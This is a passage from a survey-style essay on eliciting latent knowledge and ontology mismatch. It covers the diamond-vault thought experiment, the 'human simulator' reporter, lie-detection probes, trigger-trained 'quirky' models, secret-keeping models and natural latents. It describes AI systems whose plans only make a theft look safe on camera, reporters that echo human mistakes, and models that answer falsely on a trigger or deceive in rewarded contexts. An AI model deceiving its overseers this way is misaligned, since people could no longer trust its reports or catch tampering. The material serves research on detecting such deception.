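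This objection holds against the strangest part of the story. A network trained on pictures and text is not restricted to universes of indivisible atoms, so nothing forces it to include a giant computer outside the world in its model. It also has no written definition that a discovery in physics could make meaningless.

But examples do not settle how the agent should treat a new case if they fit more than one goal. If every diamond in the training data was natural and every imitation was glass, the data fit both "diamond" and "natural gemstone", but a diamond made in a laboratory meets only the first goal. More examples can settle that case once somebody has thought of it. The agent could also ask people, as Arbital suggests for ambiguous cases, but it would need a reliable way to identify whom to ask, and its category for those people may change too.

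A learned goal also depends on some of the model's internal states, and further training can change what those states represent. Arbital predicted that agents would find more efficient ways to represent diamonds long before they discovered new physics. In 2016, Pärnpuu thought the problem was not yet a practical one because developers can retest a system after each round of training and correct it, but this works only as long as people notice the change.

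A goal stated in fixed categories has one of the limits of a hand-written ontology, although it does not bring back the frame axioms or the labour of entering facts about the world. The categories cannot settle a distinction that nobody had drawn when people chose them. Cyc had the same trouble when a single rule covered both bronze and bronze statues, but its mistake was about the world, so a melted statue was enough to show that the rule was wrong. A learning agent may discover the difference between carbon-12 and carbon-14 by itself, but no experiment on carbon can show which of them people meant. People have to decide, and they can do so only if they find out that the agent now makes the distinction.

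## Reading the truth from a model with different concepts: the diamond vault

The simplest way to find out which distinctions a model makes is to train it to answer questions. But people can train it only on questions they can answer themselves, and a model could get all of those right by predicting what people would believe. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, an Alignment Research Center report, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) asked how to make a model state what it has worked out, even where people would be fooled. Latent knowledge is information that a model uses to make its predictions but does not reveal in them.

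### A camera and a diamond

Suppose an AI system guards a diamond in a building full of sensors and machinery. Unlike the diamond maximizer, it only has to keep one existing diamond where it is. The owners can see the room through a camera, but they don't know how to operate the machinery. The system uses a predictor, a trained model that takes the video so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and outputs a prediction of what the camera will record next. People rate some of these predicted videos, and another model learns to imitate their ratings. The system then searches through many sequences of actions and carries out the one whose predicted video gets the best rating from this second model.

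The search cannot distinguish a plan that keeps the diamond safe from one that only makes it look safe on video. One plan may keep a thief out, while another lets the thief swap the diamond for a glass replica, and the diamond appears to be in place either way. Extra cameras help only until the search finds a plan that makes the diamond look safe on all of them. Christiano and colleagues wanted to keep the owners out of an arms race with their own security system.

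But the predictor's internal state should differ between the two plans. To predict that the camera will still show a diamond after complicated tampering, the predictor has to model what the tampering does. The proposal is to attach a reporter, an extra component that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" To train it, the owners would let a weak AI operate the machinery, so people could follow everything that happened and supply correct answers. They would then use the reporter to check plans that nobody understands.

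### Two reporters with the same score

To examine what this training might produce, Christiano and colleagues assumed that the predictor and the people both reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net consists of variables, arrows from each variable to the ones it directly affects, and probabilities for how strongly it affects them. A person's net for the vault might include these arrows:

```
thief gets in → diamond in room      → what the camera shows
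thief gets in → camera tampered with → what the camera shows
```

People observe only the actions and the video. The rest are latent variables, which they have to infer. The predictor's net has the same observations, but its latent variables may be different. For example, it might have one variable for the material at each point in the building.

One possible reporter, the direct translator, works out the human variables from the predictor's. To answer where the diamond is, it goes through the points, finds the ones that contain the diamond, and checks whether they are inside the vault or in the thief's bag. The other, the human simulator, ignores everything in the predictor's state except the actions and the predicted video, and works out what a person who saw those would believe. If q is the question and v the actions and video, the two reporters compute:

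```
Translator:  Answer(q, c(predictor's latent variables, given v))
Simulator:   Answer(q, human latent variables, given v)
```

Answer stands for how people turn beliefs into words. The translation from the predictor's variables to human ones is c, which the simulator doesn't need.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that before watching the video people put the chance that the diamond is still there at 99 percent, and that they think a thief could fake the video perfectly one time in a thousand. When the video shows a diamond, the simulator calculates:

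```
(0.99 × 1) / (0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0.001) ≈ 0.99999
```

It answers "yes" with near certainty, even if the predictor's state contains every detail of a theft. The table compares the two reporters' answers to the question "Is the diamond in the room?"

| What happens | What the camera shows | Translator | Simulator | Can people label it correctly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody gets in | The diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
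| A thief carries the diamond out in full view | An empty pedestal | No | No | Yes |
| A thief takes it and tapes a photograph over the lens | An obvious photograph | No | No | Yes |
| A thief takes it and feeds the camera a perfect fake | The diamond | No | Yes | No |

Training can use only the cases that people label correctly, and both reporters get all of those right. This resembles the choice between green and grue, but grue is a contrived rule that no one would expect a learner to adopt. The simulator, by contrast, describes exactly how the vault's labels were produced, since they came from people watching videos. If people mislabel even a few cases in a predictable way, training will favour the simulator, because it reproduces their mistakes.

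Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved a general version of this in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. In their model, an evaluator rewards an agent for any answer that matches the evaluator's own best guess. If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training, its guess always equals the truth, so the policies that are best at telling the truth are also best at matching the guess. The two kinds of policy differ in any new situation where the evaluator would be wrong. A training method that doesn't distinguish between equally capable agents may therefore produce the one that simulates the evaluator.

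The theorem is less conclusive than its title suggests, because real training always favours some solutions over others. It shows that correct feedback alone does not determine which solution the agent learns. It also assumes that the agent and its developers describe the world with the same variables, so the difficulty arises even without ontology mismatch.

### If the predictor has no diamond

There is some reason for optimism when the predictor's concepts match ours. If one of its variables represents the diamond, the translator only has to look up that variable, while the simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning. But if no variable represents the diamond, the translator has to assemble the concept from other variables, and it may become more complicated than the simulator.

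Christiano and colleagues describe several ways a model's concepts could differ from people's. A predictor might represent atoms where people think of solid objects, although they considered such a clean difference unlikely. It might use higher-level patterns, such as alien principles of sociology, to forecast events without representing what any individual wants. They worried most about "messy" mismatches, in which much of the computation matches no concept people would recognize. Their evidence was that researchers in 2021 could understand only some of what happened inside language models. The 2026 results on neurons weaken that evidence, since most of the neurons Cammarata audited had a recognizable function. The worry remains, because even if a predictor's parts were recognizable, it could still take a very long rule to get from them to "the diamond is in the room".

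Christiano and colleagues avoided some of the trouble with carbon-14 and chimpanzees by asking only for "narrow elicitation", in which the reporter has to be right only about questions whose answers would be clear to anyone who understood what had happened. For example, an AI might describe the world as constantly changing physical fields, with nothing that corresponds to a lasting object. If someone asks whether the chair in a room is the one that was there a minute ago, the AI should say yes if nobody has touched it, and no if somebody has secretly replaced it with a copy. The AI only has to distinguish an ordinary reason for the chair's unchanged appearance from somebody's effort to make it look unchanged, so it doesn't need a theory of what makes a chair the same chair.

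The same approach partly works even for a mistaken concept. Suppose people explain the flu by miasma, or bad air, while the AI's model contains viruses. If ten guests catch the flu at a party, "there was miasma" is a fair translation, because something real caused the pattern of illness that people attribute to miasma. It would not be fair if a poisoner had made the guests ill. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that the boundaries are less clear here than in the chair example. Narrow elicitation makes the translator's task well defined in many cases, but it doesn't shorten c.

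### More help for the people

Christiano and colleagues tested ideas through a game in which a builder proposes a method for training the reporter and a breaker looks for a situation where the method fails. The situation only has to be possible, so a counterexample shows that the method isn't guaranteed to work, not that it would usually fail.

In one proposal, a person operates the machinery, tries to fool another person who is watching, and then labels the result. Suppose people could find 100 weaknesses in the camera's software. The operator exploits number 9, while the watcher checks only numbers 12, 17 and 90. A reporter that simulates the watcher will get this case wrong, but one that simulates a person with enough time to check all 100 will get it right. Even that reporter will miss an attack based on a fact about transistors that no person knows.

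AI assistants could teach people about transistors, but the breaker replies that they may lack the resources to teach people everything reflected in the predictor's state. Training a network to predict something does not require anyone to explain it. A network that predicts how proteins fold may take far fewer resources to train than one that can also explain to a biologist why each protein folds as it does. Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that adds little to the resources needed to build the predictor, because otherwise developers might not use it.

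People could also skip the explanations and adopt whatever Bayes net predicts the videos best. This proposal fails under ontology mismatch because the best net may have no variables for diamonds or robbers, so people who reasoned with it could predict the video but not say whether the diamond was there. Christiano and colleagues compared this to receiving the source code of a simulation that contains our world. People might recognize the right correspondence between the code and everyday objects once they found it, but nobody has specified how to check a proposed correspondence.

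*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a model under many levels of oversight and telling it each time how good the oversight is. Users then ask the model for the answer an ideal evaluator would approve. The training examples show how answers change as evaluators improve, but only up to the best evaluator available. The model could extrapolate from them to an evaluator who knows the truth, or to one who watches the same video extremely carefully. The perfect fake would fool the careful watcher.

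### A preference for simple or fast reporters

Other proposals leave the data alone and penalize some feature of the simulator. The most natural is complexity. The simulator has to contain everything people believe about how the world works, while the translator needs only one rule for each concept. Suppose it takes H bits to write down the human model, and the translator needs n rules of t bits each. With invented values of a billion bits for H and 100,000 for n:

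```
t = 1,000 bits:     translator   0.1 billion,  simulator 1 billion
t = 100,000 bits:   translator    10 billion,  simulator 1 billion
```

H stays the same as the predictor grows, but t can increase with every layer between the predictor's variables and the human ones, such as the steps from solid objects to molecules, atoms and fields. If the mismatch is large enough, a complexity penalty therefore selects the simulator. Training a separate reporter for a single question reduces n to 1, which helps a great deal, but Christiano and colleagues saw no obvious limit on t.

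Penalizing computation time looks more promising. The translator can reuse the predictor's inferences about what happens in the vault, while the simulator must make its own from the video. But a similar counterexample applies. If those inferences are fairly easy to make, the simulator needs a fixed amount of computation, and a translator that has to read many of a predictor's 10¹³ variables may need more. Christiano and colleagues thought this counterexample was weaker than the others, because cleverly chosen hard training cases might make simulation reliably slower.

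They also considered penalizing a reporter for waiting until late in the predictor's computation to answer. The translator can answer as soon as the predictor has worked out that the thief takes the diamond, whereas the simulator seems to need the finished video. But a competent thief may tamper with the camera before deciding what to do about the diamond. Once the camera has been tampered with, people will believe the diamond is safe, whatever the thief then decides. A reporter that stops at the earliest clue to what people will believe can therefore answer sooner than the translator and be penalized less.

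Another proposal is to compare the reporter's answers across cases. If two situations are nearly identical, and the reporter mentions tampering only in the one where people could see it, its answers are suspect. The breaker replies that a reporter could learn to give whatever answers look consistent to people. This would take more computation than simulating one person watching one video, but the amount again depends mainly on the human model, not on the size of the predictor.

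The weakness of these counterexamples is that they rely on extremes. They need a translation with no upper limit on its length, or a reporter that games every check, and nobody has shown that ordinary training would produce either. In 2021 Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50 percent, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25 percent. Friedl and colleagues, writing in 2026, did not offer a solution.

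### Would success prove too much?

Some researchers responded to the vault problem by arguing that a reliable reporter would have to do more than seems possible. They defined automated ontology identification as a procedure that takes a predictor and a set of easy, correctly labelled cases and finds a reporter guaranteed never to say "yes" when the true answer is "no", and to say "yes" in at least one case outside the easy set.

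Such a procedure could feed itself. Its new "yes" answers are certain to be correct, so we can add those cases to the easy set, train another predictor, and find another reporter:

```
E₀ ⊂ E₁ ⊂ E₂ ⊂ …
```

If a suitable predictor exists for every incomplete set of cases, the process continues until the reporters answer every case correctly. A few simple examples would then determine how to apply a concept in far stranger situations.

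The argument's proponents found this unbelievable, because how we extend a concept to new cases can depend on what we want it for. If a plan turned a diamond into its exact mirror image, the owners would not mind. But if a surgical robot did the same to a dog, the dog would look healthy and then starve, because its body could not use food made of molecules with the ordinary handedness. A set of easy examples of healthy and sick dogs does not show how to judge mirror images. A reporter that accepted the diamond and rejected the dog would seem to have learned our values from data that did not contain them.

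Critics found several gaps in the argument. One is that a program can improve in every round and still never handle some cases. For example, a program that can classify only short essays might gain, in each round, the ability to delete one more blank space from the end of a long essay. It would classify new essays in every round forever, but never a long essay with no blanks at the end. To rule this out, the argument has to assume that a useful predictor exists for every larger set, which is close to assuming the conclusion.

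The guarantee of no false "yes" is also much stronger than any real method could offer. If each added case has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong, then after about 700 additions there is a 50% chance that the data contain a mistake. And if the easy cases contained enough information to settle the strange ones, one good inference could extract it, so the repetition would add no information.

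The most useful reply is to let the reporter answer "unclear". The vault's owners can then choose among plans that get a definite "yes", without having to decide whether mirror images count. This achieves much of the practical aim and fits the restriction to narrow questions. But someone who had never heard of molecular handedness would not regard the mirrored dog as unclear, so the reporter would have to label as unclear a case that the people who trained it did not see as doubtful.

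### Looking for truth without labels

The simulator exists because people supply the labels, so one response is to do without them. In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues introduced a method called Contrast-Consistent Search, which Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, describe and test. It asks a language model whether a statement is true, appends "Yes" in one copy and "No" in another, and records the internal state for each. It then subtracts the average "Yes" state or "No" state, so that a probe can't simply detect which word came last. The probe turns the two states into probabilities, p₊ and p₋, and training minimizes:

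```
(p₊ − (1 − p₋))² + min(p₊, p₋)²
```

The first term is zero when the probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its denial. The second discourages answering 0.5 to everything. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25.

The formula doesn't refer to truth, though. If the prompt says that a character agrees with an answer, then "the character agrees" also changes between the two copies, and a probe that tracks it can get an equally low loss. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues showed in 2023 that the method can fail this way. The failure resembles the vault's because the probe reports somebody's opinion instead of the facts.

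Canavan and colleagues tested this method and several others, including some that learn from easy labelled examples. On school mathematics problems, adding a character's agreement to the prompt lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points, while adding extra punctuation usually lowered it by less than 5. Nearly every method sorted political statements by political leaning, even when the prompt asked whether they were factually correct.

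They also tried training sets in which almost everything was safe, as in a vault that thieves rarely enter. They scored each method by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen malicious computer command above a randomly chosen safe one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When 99 or 100 percent of the training examples were safe, no method that used those examples scored above 0.75. The best result was 0.87, from a probe trained instead on simple statements about which of two numbers is larger, but the same method scored only 0.67 on a smaller model.

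In these cases, the models represented truth, political leaning and agreement well enough for some probe to find them, and the methods picked the wrong one. These failures are serious, but they aren't examples of ontology mismatch. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) includes an experiment that does involve a missing concept. Its method searched for labels that were consistent and easy to predict from one another, according to the model itself. The method failed when "better poem" secretly meant "poem that mentions the sun", because nothing in the model's concept of a good poem pointed to the sun. However, no person could have guessed that definition either.

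### Models that give wrong answers on purpose

A more direct test needs a model that gives wrong answers while still representing the right ones. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned models on 12 datasets to make systematic errors only when "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Linear probes usually found the correct answer anyway, especially in the middle layers. The best type of probe recovered 89 percent of the difference in AUROC between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75 percent when the questions were harder than those used to train it. A separate method that flags unusual internal activity detected the untruthful answers with an AUROC of 0.95.

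This is encouraging evidence that training a model to give false answers need not erase the truth from its internal states. But the false answers were fairly superficial, because the model still had the ordinary human concept and its builders had only changed its answers when a name appeared.

The choice of training examples matters even here. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) studied a model that had learned through rewards to answer truthfully in some contexts and deceptively in others. In the truthful contexts, the true answer and the prescribed answer were always the same, so fitting a probe there could not separate the two. In the deceptive contexts they were exact opposites, and the probe's readings were inverted. A probe fitted on both kinds of context scored a perfect 1.000 on the same internal states. The experiment reproduces the problem in the vault's table on a small scale, but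 the vault's owners can't use the same fix, because it requires correct labels for cases where someone is being deceived.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found a similar pattern in Llama 3.3 70B. Probes trained on any of five kinds of truth worked well on the other four but failed to detect sycophantic lies, which tell users what they want to hear. Probes trained on every kind together worked well on all of them. Apparently, a model can contain a general signal for truth that a probe misses because the probe's training examples were too narrow.

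Some evidence also suggests that models represent truth and human opinion separately. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) compared false statements that people in a past era believed with false statements they did not. The direction that separated the two groups was nearly perpendicular to the direction for truth. If that holds generally, the model already contains what both the translator and the simulator need, and the problem is to select the right one. The paper cautions that its truth probe may respond to how likely or coherent a statement is, rather than to what the model believes.

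Probes have two other limitations that matter more as a model's concepts diverge from ours. According to *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025), a probe trained on human labels may capture how people labeled the statements rather than how the model represents them. A probe with only two outputs must also label every statement true or false, including statements about things the model has never encountered. If a model had no concept of a diamond, such a probe would still label statements about diamonds true or false.

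### Readers that answer in English

By late 2025, researchers were training language models to use in place of probes. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trained a model to take another model's internal states as input and answer questions about them in English. One test used models trained to keep a secret, such as a word they could hint at but not say. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) had tried to extract such secrets by examining internal states and by methods that used only the models' text, such as having them write the user's side of a conversation. The oracle beat every earlier method that used internal states, and it matched or beat the best text-only methods on two of three tasks.

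Secrets of this kind test whether an activation oracle can reveal what a model withholds, but not whether it can translate concepts that differ from ours, because the secret is already a human word. The oracle can also fail without any sign of it. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) found that fine-tuning an oracle can leave it unable to read particular concepts, so its failure to report a secret is weak evidence that there is none.

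A natural language autoencoder drops the questions. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, except that, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) puts it, "ordinary English" takes the place of the learned dictionary. One model, the verbalizer, describes an internal state h in words, and another, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the state from the words alone:

```
h → English description → ĥ        Reward = −(average of (h − ĥ)²)
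```

This seems to favour translation over imitation, because a description is rewarded for what it conveys about the state rather than for what people think of it. If a predictor's state represented a hidden theft, mentioning the theft should help to rebuild that state. But an early stage of training points towards imitation, because both models first learn from summaries Claude wrote of the preceding text, and such a summary gives what a reader could conclude from that text.

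*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests these autoencoders on knowledge that a model cannot or will not state when asked. One test uses English essays by people with nine native languages, and checks whether descriptions of the states of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, reveal the writer's native language. To check that the knowledge is latent, the researchers also ask the model directly, using 32 phrasings. This is a better stand-in for the vault than a planted secret, because nobody trained the model to hide the answer. But native language is still a human category, and the researchers know the right answers.

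If the model's concepts really differed from ours, no short English description would capture its state, and the state rebuilt from that description would be inaccurate. The error could warn us that something is missing, although a poor verbalizer would also produce it. A low error does not prove that the translation is good. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) points out that nothing in the training objective forces the descriptions to be faithful. The verbalizer and reconstructor train together, so they could come to use English words as a private code. One check is to give the descriptions to a reconstructor that did not train with the verbalizer.

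The Othello network remains one of the few cases in which researchers had to translate between categories that really differed. In *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim try to extend the human vocabulary instead. They freeze a language model and train only the vector for one new word on examples of a concept, then ask the model what the word means. In an early experiment, the word "lack" affected the model much as the new word did, although people would not think of the two as related. They call this a "machine-only synonym". If a model can use an ordinary English word in a sense that people don't share, a reader may misunderstand its report about the diamond even when every word is familiar.

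## When translation between two models' concepts is guaranteed

Experiments on existing models can't show that the next one will have concepts people can understand. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) looked for conditions under which this can be proved. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about some observations but explain them with different latent variables. Alice might be a person and Bob an AI system. Alice doesn't know which variables Bob uses, but she wants to be sure that her latent variable is a function of his, so that anyone who knew the value of his could in principle work out hers.

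### Two conditions

Divide the observations into two parts, X₁ and X₂, such as two places or two moments. Wentworth and Lorell consider two conditions on a latent variable, Λ:

```
Mediation:     P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)
Redundancy:    Λ = f₁(X₁)   and   Λ = f₂(X₂)
```

A latent variable Λ is a natural latent if it satisfies both mediation and redundancy. Mediation means that once you know Λ, you learn nothing more about one part by seeing the other. Redundancy means that you can work out Λ from either part alone.

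The standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium in a closed container. Let X₁ and X₂ be the exact states of the molecules in two small regions some distance apart. Temperature satisfies the redundancy condition because each region holds enough molecules to give a very precise estimate of it. It also satisfies the mediation condition because chaotic motion has erased any other connection between the regions, so once you know the temperature, learning X₁ gives you practically no further information about X₂.

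Other descriptions of the gas fail one condition or the other. The speed of one particular molecule is not redundant, since you can't learn it from the other region. "Warmer than 20 degrees" is redundant unless the temperature is very close to 20, but it does not mediate, because even if you already know the gas is warmer than 20 degrees, measuring one region at 90 lets you infer that the other is at 90 and not 30.

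### The theorem and its proof

Suppose Alice's and Bob's latent variables both mediate between X₁ and X₂. Wentworth and Lorell proved that Alice's latent variable is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, whichever mediating variable Bob uses, if and only if Alice's is also redundant.

For the "if" part, Alice's latent is redundant, so we can calculate it as either f₁(X₁) or f₂(X₂) and always get the same result. Bob's latent mediates, so once its value is fixed, X₁ and X₂ are independent, and so are f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂). Two independent quantities are always equal only if both are constant. If each could be 1 or 2, one would sometimes be 1 while the other was 2. So each value of Bob's latent goes with exactly one value of Alice's, which makes hers a function of his.

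For the "only if" part, Bob could use X₁ itself as a latent variable. X₁ mediates trivially, because once you know X₁, looking at it again tells you nothing more about X₂. Alice's latent must then be a function of X₁. Bob could equally use X₂, so Alice's latent must also be a function of X₂, which means it satisfies redundancy.

A physicist from another civilization might have no word for temperature. But if that physicist's variables explain everything that two regions of a gas have in common, they still determine the temperature. If those variables are also natural, like temperature, then the temperature determines them in turn, so both carry the same information.

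The "if" part does not use the assumption that Alice's own latent mediates, so "warmer than 20 degrees" also carries over to the foreign physics. This is helpful because few everyday concepts explain everything about the things they apply to.

### A thousand flips, twice

Most real quantities meet the conditions only approximately, so Wentworth and Lorell also proved a version that allows for errors. They measure the errors in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in the toss of a fair coin. In their example, Carol has a coin and considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and notes whether heads or tails came up more often, then repeats this with another 1,000 flips.

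The bias mediates exactly between the two batches, since nothing else connects them. The majority in the first batch is only roughly redundant, because the second batch usually, but not always, has the same majority. Someone who saw only the second batch would have an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about the first majority. A rough check gives about 0.06 bits. A thousand flips are enough to estimate the bias to within about 0.03, so the majority is in doubt only if the bias is within 0.03 of one half, which has a probability of 0.06 and leaves about one bit of uncertainty.

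The theorem limits the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows only the bias to the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error:

```
0 + 2 × 0.058 ≈ 0.12 bits
```

The first batch determines its own majority exactly, so only one of the two redundancy errors is above zero. A more careful count lowers the limit to 0.058.

### How often such latents exist

Exact natural latents are rare. *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* gives a simple example. Alice sees a fair coin toss, 0 or 1, and Bob sees a copy, except that one time in a hundred a fresh toss replaces the copy. Each tries to calculate a result from their own number that always matches the other's. Because Alice's 0 can occur with Bob's 0 or Bob's 1, Bob's calculation must give the same result for both. The same reasoning applies to Alice's calculation. They can therefore be sure to agree only on a constant,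 even though their numbers share 0.955 bits of information.

The sequel, *Approximate natural latents have exact prices*, works out how close one can get. It measures redundancy errors by how much Bob's view would still teach Alice about the concept after she has used her own, and the reverse. If the concept mediates exactly, then:

```
Alice's error + Bob's error  =  information in the concept
                                − information the two views share
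```

Suppose Bob's copy is wrong one time in ten. The two numbers share 0.531 bits, but the simplest latent that fully explains the link between them contains 0.873 bits, so the errors add up to the difference, 0.342 bits.

For two camera feeds of one room, treated as bell-curve measurements with correlation ρ, the smallest error for each view is ½ log₂(1 + ρ). It rises towards half a bit as the views become more alike and drops to zero only when they are identical. Half a bit matters little when the views overlap strongly, since at a correlation of 0.999 they share about 4.5 bits. At 0.5, however, they share 0.21 bits and the error is 0.29 bits for each view, so a concept that explained the whole connection would contain more private information than shared information. The error falls quickly if the concept is allowed to leave a little of the connection unexplained.

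### What the agents must already agree on

The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob make the same predictions. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* shows that nearly the same predictions may not be enough. In its example, a channel takes in a million bits and puts out a million. Alice is almost certain that the channel copies its input, and Bob is almost certain that its output is random. Each gives the other's theory a probability of about one in 2⁵⁰, so their predictions differ by only about 50 bits of Kullback-Leibler divergence. But Alice's natural latent is the entire message, while Bob's is empty.

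In an ordinary sense, Alice and Bob don't agree at all, because if they were shown the input, Alice would predict every bit of the output and Bob would predict none. The example therefore counts more against this measure of closeness than against the idea that people and models with similar expectations will have similar concepts. It does show that a natural latent can change suddenly, since one faithful transmission would convince Bob of Alice's theory and give him a million-bit concept he had lacked.

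Alice and Bob must also agree on how to divide the observations. Suppose they split the same gas into the positions of all its molecules and the speeds of all its molecules, instead of into two regions. In an ideal gas in a fixed container, the positions carry no information about the temperature, so temperature is no longer redundant and the theorem does not cover it.

### Does this settle which predicates are right?

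The conditions do exclude some bad concepts, such as "fridgeon", which applies to every particle whenever Fodor's fridge is running. Nobody can tell whether the fridge is running by examining a distant particle, so being a fridgeon is not redundant across separate pieces of matter.

Natural latents also explain why some categories seem natural. *A visual guide to natural latents* describes a field of tall yellow sunflowers and short red tulips. Height and colour are correlated across the whole field but not within either species, and either one is enough to identify the species. A second observer who sorted the plants into "snarks" and "boojums", with slightly different cut-offs for height and colour, would end up with nearly the same two groups. By contrast, few outsiders would learn what counts as polite in Victorian society from a handful of examples. The guide adds that a category is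 natural only relative to a set of data. If somebody painted all the tulips blue, the definition of a tulip as short and red would have to change.

The theorem does not apply when one person expects emeralds to look green tomorrow and another expects them to look blue, because their predictions differ. It assumes that the agents have already settled what to expect, which the choice between green and grue was supposed to decide. Its conditions replace the question of which predicates are right with the questions of which predictions to make and which parts of the world to compare. That is some progress, because people can test most predictions, but it doesn't provide an independent standard for choosing predicates.

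The diamond vault shows another limit, because redundancy requires the observations to reveal the concept and the video cannot reveal a perfect fake. The owners could choose other observations, such as two later inspections by different jewellers. If either inspection alone would settle whether the diamond is real, and the system's internal variables explain everything the two inspections have in common, then the answer is a function of those variables. This holds even if the inspections never take place, but the system must model such inspections as well as the camera.

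Even then, the theorem guarantees only that a translation exists. In the case that proves the "only if" part, Bob's latent is the raw observation, so translating it requires all the computation needed to recognize the diamond. The proof doesn't limit the translation's length, and the direct translator lost to the human simulator because its translation was long. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents who want to communicate still have to find out which words refer to which latents.

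### Do models converge in practice?

Wentworth and Lorell expect many kinds of minds to end up with natural latents where these exist. A natural latent is the smallest summary that explains the link between two parts of the world, which makes it useful to a system with limited capacity. As evidence that neural networks already converge, they cite *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), which proposes that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are approaching one shared statistical model of reality. The title compares pictures and text to the shadows in Plato's cave, which are all the prisoners there see of real things.

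Huh and colleagues compared models by checking whether they place the same items close together. To compare a vision model with a language model, they used pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. Suppose we take the ten pictures that the vision model places closest to a picture of a cup, and the ten captions that the language model places closest to the cup's caption. If three of those pictures have their captions among the ten, the cup's score is 0.3. The models' alignment is the average score over all the pictures. Language models that were better at predicting text aligned better with vision models. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on a wide range of tasks were more similar to one another than the weak ones were.

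Huh and colleagues suggest that this happens because fewer representations can handle many tasks than can handle a few. That fits the orbit networks, where one narrow task could be solved with either Kepler's description or Newton's. They also note a limit, that different senses may capture different information. Touch, for example, can convey an object's shape but not its colour.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that many similarity scores rise with model size even if the models have nothing in common. For scores that compare the overall arrangement of the data, the score expected by chance grows with the number of values in each internal state. Researchers also often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two models with 12 layers each allow 144 comparisons, and two with 48 layers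 each allow 2,304, so the deeper pair has more opportunities to match by chance.

To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the data so that each picture went with a random caption, recalculated the scores many times, and counted only similarity beyond what shuffled data would usually produce. They shuffled before picking the best layer, so the correction covers that step too. Most of the apparent convergence in overall arrangement then disappeared. The overlap between models in each item's nearest neighbours remained. The overlap expected by chance is low (about 1 percent with ten neighbours and a thousand items) and does not depend on the size of the models. But the distances to those neighbours did not match across models. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on which things are near which.

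Later work has questioned parts of this correction and its interpretation. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the two kinds of score differ in what they compare as well as in scale, which makes the contrast between them hard to interpret. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) rank standards of agreement from weak to strong, placing the original hypothesis at the strong end and its main evidence, neighbour overlap, near the weak end. They also show that correcting the best match over all layers can itself remove the growth in overall similarity, so whether the whole arrangement converges remains open.

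*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming", but finds no consensus on what the models are converging to. "Overwhelming" seems fair if convergence means that models agree on which items are neighbours, but too strong for any more demanding kind of agreement.

### What a similarity score leaves out

Two models can agree perfectly about neighbours and still divide up the world differently. Suppose each model places four items on a line:

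```
            Robin   Penguin   Cup    Mug
Model A       0        1      10     11
Model B       0        1       2.5    3.5
```

In both models, the robin and the penguin are each other's nearest neighbours, as are the cup and the mug, so the overlap score is perfect when only the nearest neighbour is counted. But Model A places the birds far from the crockery, while Model B places the penguin almost as close to the cup as to the robin. We cannot tell from this score whether either model has a category of birds, or where it would put a bat.

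The Othello categories show that a score can mislead in both directions. One network might represent discs as black or white, and another as "mine" or "theirs". If every test position comes from Black's turn, the two descriptions match and the score is perfect, although the categories are different. The score will fall if the test mixes both players' turns, even though the translation is still exact. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem is about whether such a translation exists, and a translation does not have to keep neighbours together.

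*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that similarity does not determine what a representation is about, and that some of the reported alignment may come from chance correlations. It recommends studying how a representation works within the whole system. Stitching, an older method that Huh and colleagues describe, comes closer to this. Researchers connect the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a simple trained layer, then check whether the combined network still performs its task. In one case, a single linear map from a vision model to a language model let the pair caption pictures and answer questions about them.

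Stitching connects two models with a layer to test whether one can use the other's internal states, which gives much better evidence of a working translation than a similarity score. But researchers cannot attach such a layer to a person, so translating into human concepts still requires correctly labelled examples.
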